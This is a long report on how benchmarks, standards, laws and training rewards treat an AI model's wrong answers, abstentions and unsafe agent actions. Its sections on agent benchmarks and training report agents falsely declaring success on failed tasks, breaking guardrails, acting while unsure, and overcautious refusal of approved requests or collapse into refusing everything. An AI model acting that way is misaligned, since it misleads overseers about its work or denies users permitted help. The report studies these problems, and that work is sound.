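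They also found that mistakes in an answer key distort measures of confidence more than they distort accuracy, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

In February 2026 NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), which separates two meanings of a single accuracy figure: how well a model does on the benchmark's questions, and how well it would do on all similar questions. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test several times and always gets the same 80 questions right. Its accuracy on that test is 80%, with no uncertainty. But if the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the pool runs from about 72% to 88%. So one model can clearly beat another on the test even when there isn't good evidence that it would do better on other questions.

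NIST uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate methods for estimating both figures. Both are still the proportion of correct outputs, so answering "I don't know" earns a model no credit in either.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, is the furthest from a common score because it leaves each organisation to build an assessment around its own goals. But NIST had launched a testing programme with hidden data and common scoring a month earlier, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text. It would be simple to reform, because NIST could count wrong answers and abstentions for every model it tests without asking companies to report them.

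### International, European and industry standards

In November 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published an overview of AI testing (ISO, 2025). The document that matters most for chatbots, TS 42119-8, will cover how to assess systems that produce text in response to text. ISO lists it as an approved project with a working draft. The public abstract mentions red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and ways of interpreting results, but no particular metric.

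Singapore proposed this standard. Enterprise Singapore says in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* that the standard will make test results more reproducible and comparable. Those aims don't favour one score over another, because evaluators can reproduce and compare accuracy too. The draft stage is the easiest time to add a sentence about abstentions. NIST has outlined its own testing standard in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* and asks reviewers how it would fit with the ISO/IEC guidance.

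CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 of the Act requires providers to declare each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It doesn't require error bars or abstention counts, but it leaves the choice of metric open, so a European standard could require providers to state how often a system is wrong and how often it declines to answer.

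MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and academics, does specify a score. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, measures the share of a chatbot's replies that break safety guidelines and turns it into a grade from "poor" to "excellent". This error rate covers unsafe replies rather than false ones, so a model could earn the top grade and still invent facts about harmless subjects.

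### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but can carry legal weight. Developers who don't sign it may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, and the code gives signatories a ready-made way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety chapter may also shape expectations outside Europe.

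Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers of the most capable models must send a report to the EU's AI Office before release. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and explain how the developer scored them. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

Five samples are too few to estimate an error rate well. If a model answers 20% of the questions wrongly, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five random samples include none of its errors. But the AI Office may ask for more, and 400 samples would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points. Its officials could then count wrong answers and abstentions themselves, but only on tests of systemic risks. Customers might never see the result.

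The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) strengthened the reporting duties instead of setting numerical targets. It contained no key performance indicators and stated that none should be expected in the final version.

### What the American laws require

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law uses numbers to define which companies it covers and what counts as a catastrophe, but it names no benchmark or metric, so a developer can satisfy it with a summary in words.

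New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028. Neither law's main duties cover how a developer scores a test.

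Audits could still matter if a developer promised in its framework to publish its error and abstention counts, because an auditor could check that it had done so. But these laws are meant to prevent catastrophes and give developers little reason to make such a promise about everyday factual questions.

The federal government has been less open. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that officials had disclosed neither the framework nor its testing metrics. They had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until they disclose the metrics, customers can't ask companies for scores on them.

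### What government evaluators could ask for

Some governments test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to an international network whose guide for outside evaluators came out in July, when members met in Seoul (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Under the guide, evaluators should report uncertainty estimates but need not count errors and abstentions separately. They should also choose a metric that suits their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or worst-case figures for risk.

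The guide also points evaluators to Inspect, a free testing program that the UK institute created. Inspect marks a response that gives no answer separately from a wrong one, but its default conversion into numbers has scored both as 0. Changing a default like this needs no law or negotiation, and it would affect every evaluator who doesn't override it. Defaults have a similar effect in statistics, where the stars that R prints by default help to keep the 0.05 threshold in use.

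Governments shouldn't penalise wrong answers in every test, however. When an evaluator is testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a model that responds "I don't know" may be withholding an answer it could give, and a low score would then make it look safer than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may need to change their prompts to reduce refusals. Evaluators running such tests are right to tell the model to make its best guess.

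A low score can have legal value. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid independent outside evaluation under the EU code by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and benchmark performance is part of the proof. A developer might therefore benefit if its model scored low by abstaining on dangerous questions it could have answered.

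### A contract that counts wrong answers

Buyers have an advantage over legislators because they can work out what a wrong answer costs them. Suppose each right answer from a tax office's chatbot saves $5 of staff time, and each wrong one costs $45 to fix. A wrong answer then loses nine times what a right answer gains, so the error penalty is L = 9, and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

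The US government is a very large buyer, and an executive order of July 2025 tells its agencies to buy only language models that meet certain principles. The order is mainly about political bias, but one principle is that a model should "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The order sets no test for this, so a supplier can promise it without measuring anything.

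A contract could supply the test. The following clause is an illustration, not taken from any real contract:

> Before accepting the model, the buyer will choose 2,000 questions at random from its own past enquiries and keep them secret from the supplier. The instructions will tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The buyer may reject the model if it gives more than 60 wrong answers or fewer than 1,400 right ones. The buyer may repeat the test with new questions whenever the supplier changes the model.

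Two imaginary models show how the clause would work.

| Per 2,000 questions | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Wrong | 50 | 250 |
| Abstained | 450 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Value to the tax office | $5,250 | −$2,750 |
| Outcome under the clause | Accept | Reject |

The bold model would win a contest judged on accuracy, but using it would cost the tax office money. The clause needs to set a minimum number of right answers as well as a limit on wrong ones, because otherwise a model that never answered would pass.

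Chance can decide whether a model near the limit passes. A model that gives wrong answers to exactly 3% of all such questions would fail almost half the time. But a model with a true error rate of 2.4% would pass more than 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 3.8% would fail more than 95% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key matter too. If 3% of its entries were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly could still be marked wrong 60 times, the most the limit allows.

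Even a small customer can run such a test, but only a large one can expect a supplier to change its model in response. Governments can also attach conditions to the support they give developers. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) proposes requiring developers who receive substantial computing power from the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme, to report scores on a set list of benchmarks, describe the test conditions and accept some independent testing. Reporting abstention counts as well would take them almost no extra work.

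### Should a law name a metric?

A metric written into law can stay there after it stops being useful. Developers make a benchmark obsolete within a few years, and a legislature may need that long to amend a law. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build AI safety benchmarks, reports that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire one. A legislature that named a benchmark in a law would therefore have no agreed procedure to follow when the benchmark became obsolete.

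Companies may also help to write the rules that apply to them. NIST's AI 800-2 draft draws on the agency's work with leading American AI organisations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. These ties don't make the benchmark biased, and public agencies need the companies' expertise. But a company whose models guess a lot would have a reason to argue for a low error penalty if a committee had to set one.

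Developers may treat any requirement as a form to fill in, as many authors did with conference checklists. A large fine doesn't prevent this if nobody collects it, as happened with overdue clinical trial results.

A regulator, like a conference, could avoid much of this trouble by requiring counts instead of a score. Any company that advertises a model's accuracy on a benchmark would have to state beside it how many questions the model got right, got wrong and declined to answer, and what instructions it was given about guessing. The rule wouldn't name a benchmark, so it would still work when companies moved on to new ones. It also wouldn't set a penalty for wrong answers, which companies could lobby to change. Checking the numbers would still require an audit or a second test.

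The counts would describe how the model behaved under only one set of instructions. A regulator could ask for counts under two sets, such as "make your best guess" and "answer only if you are more than 90% sure". This would require a second run.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for similar disclosure wherever companies use benchmarks to show that they comply with a rule. They would have to reveal how hard the questions are, whether they have checked for test questions in the training data, and when the benchmark was last substantially updated, but not necessarily the questions themselves. The paper concedes that transparency is a weak instrument but calls it a precondition for stronger ones.

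Even with disclosure, companies could keep accuracy as the headline metric, but buyers don't have to rely on it. The tax office can reject a model for its 250 wrong answers, whatever score the supplier announces.

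## Can scores reward safe conduct other than admitting uncertainty?

A chatbot that only answers questions can at worst give a false answer, which somebody may still catch. But developers now also use models as agents, which act through tools to edit records, send emails or make payments. An unsure agent should sometimes stop before it acts, and most agent benchmarks give it no credit for stopping. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the resulting incentive to go ahead "compliance bias". They argue that acting while unsure does more harm than guessing at a fact, because people often can't undo what an agent has done, its later steps build on the mistake, and it usually leaves no record of what it assumed.

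### A lucky guess scores as well as a check

In one of their examples, a user writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" at a company with two employees called Sarah. An agent that picks one has a 50% chance of paying the right person. An agent that asks which Sarah the user means scores 0 if the benchmark has nobody to reply, so any guess has a better expected score than abstaining, as with accuracy.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found this incentive in three well-known benchmarks. For AgentBench's database tasks, the grader checks whether the final table matches the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record ID correctly scores the same as one that looked it up. WebArena's grader checks the final state of a website, and an agent that spends extra steps on checking may reach the step limit and score nothing. GAIA's grader checks only the final answer.

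Checking still raises an agent's score on average when the agent can do it alone, since many guesses are wrong. The scoring fails to reward checking mainly when only a person can supply the missing information. It also gives very different failures the same score. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders of web agents give 0 both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

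Some newer benchmarks don't let the agent ask the user questions. In AutomationBench, a test of office work across several apps, the agent gets one instruction and no further contact with the user. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reprints a set of agent instructions for this benchmark that includes the line "Do not ask clarifying questions." That advice is sensible for this test, but following it would be a bad habit when a user is available to answer.

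### Two benchmarks with a gate

A benchmark's designers can make safe conduct a condition for earning any credit on a task. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes an early version of such a benchmark from the software company Zapier. A typical task is to find out from a policy document which of two clashing meetings takes priority, relabel the other and post a summary. A program then checks the final state of the simulated apps. Some checks fail an agent for doing something it shouldn't, such as emailing the whole company in the hope of reaching the right person. An agent earned credit only if it passed every check, which the best model did on 9.9% of tasks.

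Artificial Analysis runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA, which separates unfinished work from broken rules. It sorts the checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. The score for a task is the share of objectives achieved, or 0 if the agent broke any guardrail.

The gate lowers even the best models' scores a lot. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported that every model broke guardrails, averaging from 0.46 to 1.26 violations per task. Claude Fable 5 achieved 73% of the objectives but scored 48.6%, losing a third of its credit. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on objectives on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard, with 94%, but third on the gated score, with 77.8%. Two settings of Gemini 4 Neon were ahead of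 it by less than two points, too little to matter much on 657 tasks.

The second benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, has 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Agents write memos and other documents, and a panel of AI judges checks each one against 44 to 90 yes-or-no criteria. When the benchmark launched in July, its main score was the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). This standard is severe, because a model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria would meet them all only about 11% of the time.

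Version 1.1 added a check for hallucinations because Harvey's studies had found that they strongly influenced which documents lawyers preferred. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one AI judge lists statements that seem to contradict the source documents or have no basis in them, and another challenges each item. The task scores 0 if any "material" hallucination survives, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The check doesn't cover citations of case law, which are a well-known weakness of AI legal work.

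On Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* page, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen. But it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and came tenth, with a score of 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at high effort, met 92.5% of the criteria, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, and came third, with 13.3%. The gate probably explains much of the difference in their scores, but the leaderboard doesn't show how often each model would have passed without it.

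### Completing more and ranking lower

Two imaginary agents show what a gate can do. For simplicity, each task has a single objective.

| Per 100 tasks | Bold agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no guardrail broken | 70 | 75 |
| Completed, guardrail broken | 20 | 3 |
| Not completed, guardrail broken | 8 | 0 |
| Stopped to ask for help | 0 | 20 |
| Not completed, no harm done | 2 | 2 |
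| **Score for completion only** | 90 | 78 |
| **Score with a gate** | 70 | 75 |
| **Score with a gate and 1 point off per task with a broken guardrail** | 42 | 72 |

The bold agent completes 12 more tasks than the careful agent but scores 5 points lower under the gate. The gated score still leaves out part of the difference between them, because the bold agent's eight harmful failures score 0, the same as the careful agent's 20 requests for help.

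A gate can only take away credit that an agent would otherwise have earned on that task. Suppose an agent has achieved 80% of the objectives, and one more step would achieve the rest but might break a guardrail, which would cut its score to 0. The step raises its expected score if the risk is below 20%. If the agent has achieved nothing so far, a step that could complete the task raises its expected score at any risk below 100%. Harvey LAB-AA has a similar problem. It gives agents a tool for abandoning a task they find impossible, but an abandoned task scores 0, the same as one with a hallucination, so an agent that invents something scores no worse than one that gives up.

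To make stopping worthwhile, a score has to penalize a violation more than a pause. The scenarios in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), for example, award 100 points for a successful system launch, deduct 150 for a failed one, and give 0 for halting. L is therefore 1.5, and by the formula for the confidence threshold, an agent should launch only if the launch is more than 60% likely to succeed.

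### What would a grader have to observe?

| Behaviour | What the grader must observe | How the score could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing information | Whether the agent lacked something it needed, and whether it asked for that | Needless questions can earn credit |
| Staying within permission | The agent's permissions and everything it did | An agent that does nothing breaks no rules |
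| Reporting its own failure | The agent's final report and the true outcome | An agent that always reports failure never hides one |
| Refusing harmful requests | Whether the request was harmful, and how much of it the agent carried out | Refusing everything looks safe, and so does incompetence |

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the first behaviour with 144 scenarios about staff records and computer servers. In 120 of them, the agent should have stopped because it lacked a detail, couldn't confirm the state of a system or didn't have approval. In the other 24, the user had supplied what was missing. The first two columns of figures show their results for GPT-4o, an older model, and the third is derived from those two.

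| GPT-4o | Stopped when it should | Acted when it should | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to work efficiently | 53% | 79% | 58% |
| Told to avoid guessing and confirm sensitive steps | 83% | 4% | 70% |
| Checks enforced by separate software | 90% | 92% | 90% |

The overall figure makes the cautious instructions look like an improvement, even though the agent given them carried out only one of 24 approved requests. An agent that always stopped would score even higher, at 83%. Averaging the first two columns removes the reward for needless stops, because the cautious agent then gets 44% and one that always stops 50%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also count how often a stop names what is missing, since a vague refusal doesn't help the user.

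Their results are weaker evidence for the enforced checks, because the agent in the third row also had an instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That instruction alone might explain much of the recovery in the second column.

**Permissions** are easier to grade, because a program can compare the apps before and after the task. But this comparison will miss an agent that reads a confidential file or reverses a forbidden change before it finishes. A count of violations is also not informative on its own. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, is among those with the fewest violations on AutomationBench-AA, at 0.00 per task, but it may have attempted very little. Multiplying by the share of objectives achieved solves this, as long as changing nothing is the right outcome in only a few tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an audit of another benchmark, τ-bench, in which an agent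 that gave only empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

**Reporting failure** earns no credit on most benchmarks, and the agents in Shepard and Salimans' tests rarely did it. Claude Opus declared success on 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT 5.4 on 84% and Gemini on 91%. Since Opus completed only 9.9% of the tasks, at most about 13% of its declarations of success were true. A grader already checks whether each task succeeded, so it could score honest reporting by comparing that result with the agent's last message. It could also ask the agent for the probability that it had succeeded and score the answer with a proper scoring rule, which would give the agent no reason to report failure every time.

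**Refusals** are the hardest to score well. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

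2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models with usable results.

Another of the four, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Its main score does not count refusals, so a model that tries to help a criminal and fails looks as safe as one that declines. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came out safest of the 18 that Wang and colleagues could compare on three benchmarks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

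### Safetywashing

A benchmark can also carry the word "safety" while mostly measuring how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, which captured 71% of the variation.
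3. They calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
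| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. This would be misleading because, as the last two rows show, the larger model would probably also be more sycophantic and know more about weapons.

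A property can be important even if the correlation is high. People benefit, for example, if more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues argue that such a property will improve anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would have one too.

Their results also cover two ways of scoring a model's confidence. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error had only 0.20. This is because the second term of the expected Brier score, p(1 − p), shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, however poorly its confidence is calibrated. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer calibration error for comparing models, but an evaluator still needs to report accuracy alongside either score.

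Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. Later work suggests that estimating this correlation reliably takes many models. When Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16, although F1, calculated from the same verdicts, still correlated with MMLU at 0.76. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm also vanished when the number of models grew from seven to 18. The benchmarks ranked those 18 models in different orders, so none of them can serve alone as a general safety score.

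### A separate test or a condition in the headline?

**A separate test** can show readers what went wrong and how badly, whereas a gate gives the same 0 for a mislabelled meeting as for an email that exposes every customer's data. Most existing safety benchmarks don't make that distinction, though. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 graded the severity of harm.

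A separate test can also take account of how often a danger comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content. After allowing for how often people make each kind of request, it would fail to refuse about one query in 90,000 for the first and one in 110 for the second. (The paper prints a lower rate for the second, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

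Gated scores can also hide a decline in safety. Suppose an agent achieves 50% of its objectives and breaks a guardrail on 10% of tasks, while its successor achieves 80% and breaks one on 20%. If the violations are spread evenly, the gated score rises from 45 to 64, although the new agent breaks the rules twice as often. A company that presented this rise as progress on safety would be safetywashing, which the score was designed to prevent.

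The case for a gate is that it stops developers from raising the headline number while ignoring the safety result. A separate safety table is as easy to overlook as the confidence intervals that authors printed beside their p-values. Notes on how to use a benchmark don't help much either. According to Ren and colleagues, the designers of BBQ, a test of social bias, included one set of questions only to check reading comprehension, yet Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as evidence of safety.

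Gates need reliable checks, however, because one false alarm gives the whole task a score of 0. If a task has ten guardrails and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, about 10% of perfect work will score 0. Programmatic checks can be tested and corrected, but an AI judge's opinion that a hallucination is "material" is harder to verify.

Evaluators can use different designs for different kinds of conduct. A gate suits conduct that comes up in ordinary work, such as respecting permissions and not inventing facts, especially if the evaluator also publishes the parts of the score, as Artificial Analysis does with objectives and violations. Refusals need a separate test, because a request to help with a crime doesn't belong among a company's routine office tasks. That test also needs harmless requests, to detect a model that refuses everything.

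## Do models become more reliable under new scores, or only better at the test?

A new scoring rule helps users only if developers use it to train or choose models, and if the caution those models learn persists when users don't mention a penalty. Someone must first decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers, and published results show how much that decision matters.

### The winner depends on the penalty

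*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* rescored published results for four groups of models and found eight pairs of models whose order reverses at some penalty below 2.3 points for a wrong answer. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtakes one with 39% once the penalty exceeds 0.834 points.

The figures fit the results for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 (at high effort) that Jackson and colleagues published when AA-Omniscience launched. Haiku's hallucination rate of 26% corresponds to about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 49 for GPT-5.

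| Penalty L | Threshold t | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 14 |
| 0.834 | 45% | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 50% | −6 | −10 |
| 3 | 75% | −50 | −109 |

If the more accurate of two models also makes more errors, their ranking must reverse at some penalty for wrong answers. Here, a leaderboard with a penalty of 0.8 would rank the pair differently from one with a penalty of 1. No calculation can show which penalty is right, because that depends on a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does.

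Other design choices can matter as much. On the coding leaderboard SWE-fficiency, a few very bad results can dominate a model's score. When researchers limited how much any one task could lower a score, six of the eight entries changed rank, according to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026).

Some rankings depend less on the scoring rule. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, and its main score gives no credit for abstentions classed as implicit. Giving them half credit left the ranking almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.958) and the top two in place. With full credit, though, Claude Opus 4.7 would fall from second place to below GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

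Evaluators can avoid the choice by publishing a curve of each model's score at every threshold. Ravikumar shows that such a curve covers every sensible set of rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because adding a constant to all three or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. The curve also shows where a model starts to score below one that never answers, which happens when the threshold passes the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted. That accuracy was 42% for Haiku and 44% for GPT-5, and both models are already past this point when Haiku overtakes GPT-5.

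A curve doesn't rank the models, however, and leaderboards exist to rank them. Averaging the curve into one number produces a ranking, but it also sets a penalty for wrong answers without the evaluator having to defend it. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, and the evaluator averages over all values of t from 0 to 1. An abstention then earns half a point on average. If the models behave the same way at every threshold, the ranking is exactly the same as with L = 1.

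### How a penalty can teach a model to stop answering

Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model responds to many questions, a program scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the program deducts points for errors, this should teach the model to answer only when it is likely enough to be right, but it can also teach the model not to answer any questions.

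Suppose a model gets 25% of hard questions right and 95% of easy ones, and 80% of its training questions are hard. With L = 1, its average reward is:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −0.22 |
| Answers nothing | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 0.18 |

The third behaviour is the best, but training can get stuck at the second. *Abstention as an Action* explains how:

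1. The model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average.
2. Training makes it less willing to answer. Much of that willingness is shared across questions, so it falls for the easy ones too.
3. The model can learn that answering pays only by answering. If it answers a question with probability p, the push on its willingness is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The lesson that easy questions are worth answering therefore fades as the model stops answering them.
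4. Developers usually add a second term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. This pull shrinks by the same factor, so it can't rescue the model.
5. The average reward meanwhile climbs from −0.22 towards 0. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

*KARL* (2026) describes the same outcome for a popular training method that compares several responses to each question. When the model abstains every time, all the responses score 0, so it has no difference in scores to learn from.

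That method can also undo the chosen penalty, because it divides the scores by their spread within each group of responses. If a group has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets the same weight whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. So once answers become rare, a penalty of 9 acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%.

The collapse also happens in real models. *Abstention as an Action* reports three training runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The researchers tested it on 500 questions that it could nearly always answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. When the researchers repeated the training without the rewards for hard questions, the model kept answering. A larger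 version, trained only once, also collapsed but began to answer again after more than 6,000 steps.

The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they made the model choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. A model that can refuse in any words might behave differently.

### Two ways to prevent the collapse

The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and give its confidence. It earns one reward for being right and another, based on the Brier score, for accurate confidence. After training, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. The model can't get stuck refusing, because it has no option to refuse during training, and one model can serve users with different thresholds.

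The reward for being right has to outweigh the Brier score, or the model may learn to give wrong answers and assign them low confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that training on the Brier score alone produced an accuracy of about half a percent and a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005. The rewards in the same comparison that were not pure calibration scores produced accuracies of 44% to 72%.

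With the combined reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B was confident enough to answer about 80% of the questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But the researchers read its confidence from its internal state with a small extra program, so these results don't show that the model could state its confidence in words.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps abstention in the training but varies its reward. If an earlier version of the model had probability p of getting a question right, the reward for abstaining is 1 − p, less a deduction that changes during training to prevent collapse. Before that deduction, answering has the higher expected reward when p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 50%. This rule is simple, but it can't be adjusted to require more caution when errors are more harmful.

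### What penalties in training have achieved

Several studies have trained models with such rewards and reduced their errors without a collapse. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents to consult, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) used the same kind of reward with a range of penalties to train Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

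| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on CRAG, before training | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| Llama, no credit for abstaining over an error | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama, L = 1 | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Qwen on MATH, L = 0 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen, L = 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen, L = 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% |

With L = 1, both models gave about half as many wrong answers as they did after ordinary training, and lost only a few right ones. The loss of right answers was larger when the model knew less. Wei and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of questions without giving it any documents. The penalty cut its wrong answers from 71% to 13%, but also cut its right answers from 29% to 19%.

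Mohamadi and colleagues saw a temporary and a permanent collapse when they trained a smaller model on logic puzzles. With L = 10, abstentions on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. A developer who stopped the first run at step 80 would have thought it had failed too.

They also tried to train a single model to adapt to whatever penalty was stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate on MATH varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. Open rubrics are attractive partly because one model could rank first at every penalty, and this experiment suggests that such a model is hard to train.

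Rewarding accurate confidence has also worked. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. They also required the other version to state its confidence, and deducted points according to its Brier score. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence.

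| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for being right | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy, and it improved calibration even on subjects the model had not trained on, where ordinary training had made calibration worse. An error of 0.21 is still large, since it means that stated confidence is off by about 21 percentage points on average.

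All of these models are small, and the researchers could check every answer automatically. The results show that a score can change how a model behaves, but not how much it would change a leading model's behavior.

### From the test to ordinary use

A model can apply what it has learned to a new subject and still fail when the wording of the request changes. Moon trained OLMo 3, a small open model, to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold it had not seen in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon kept that threshold in the prompt but added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93%.

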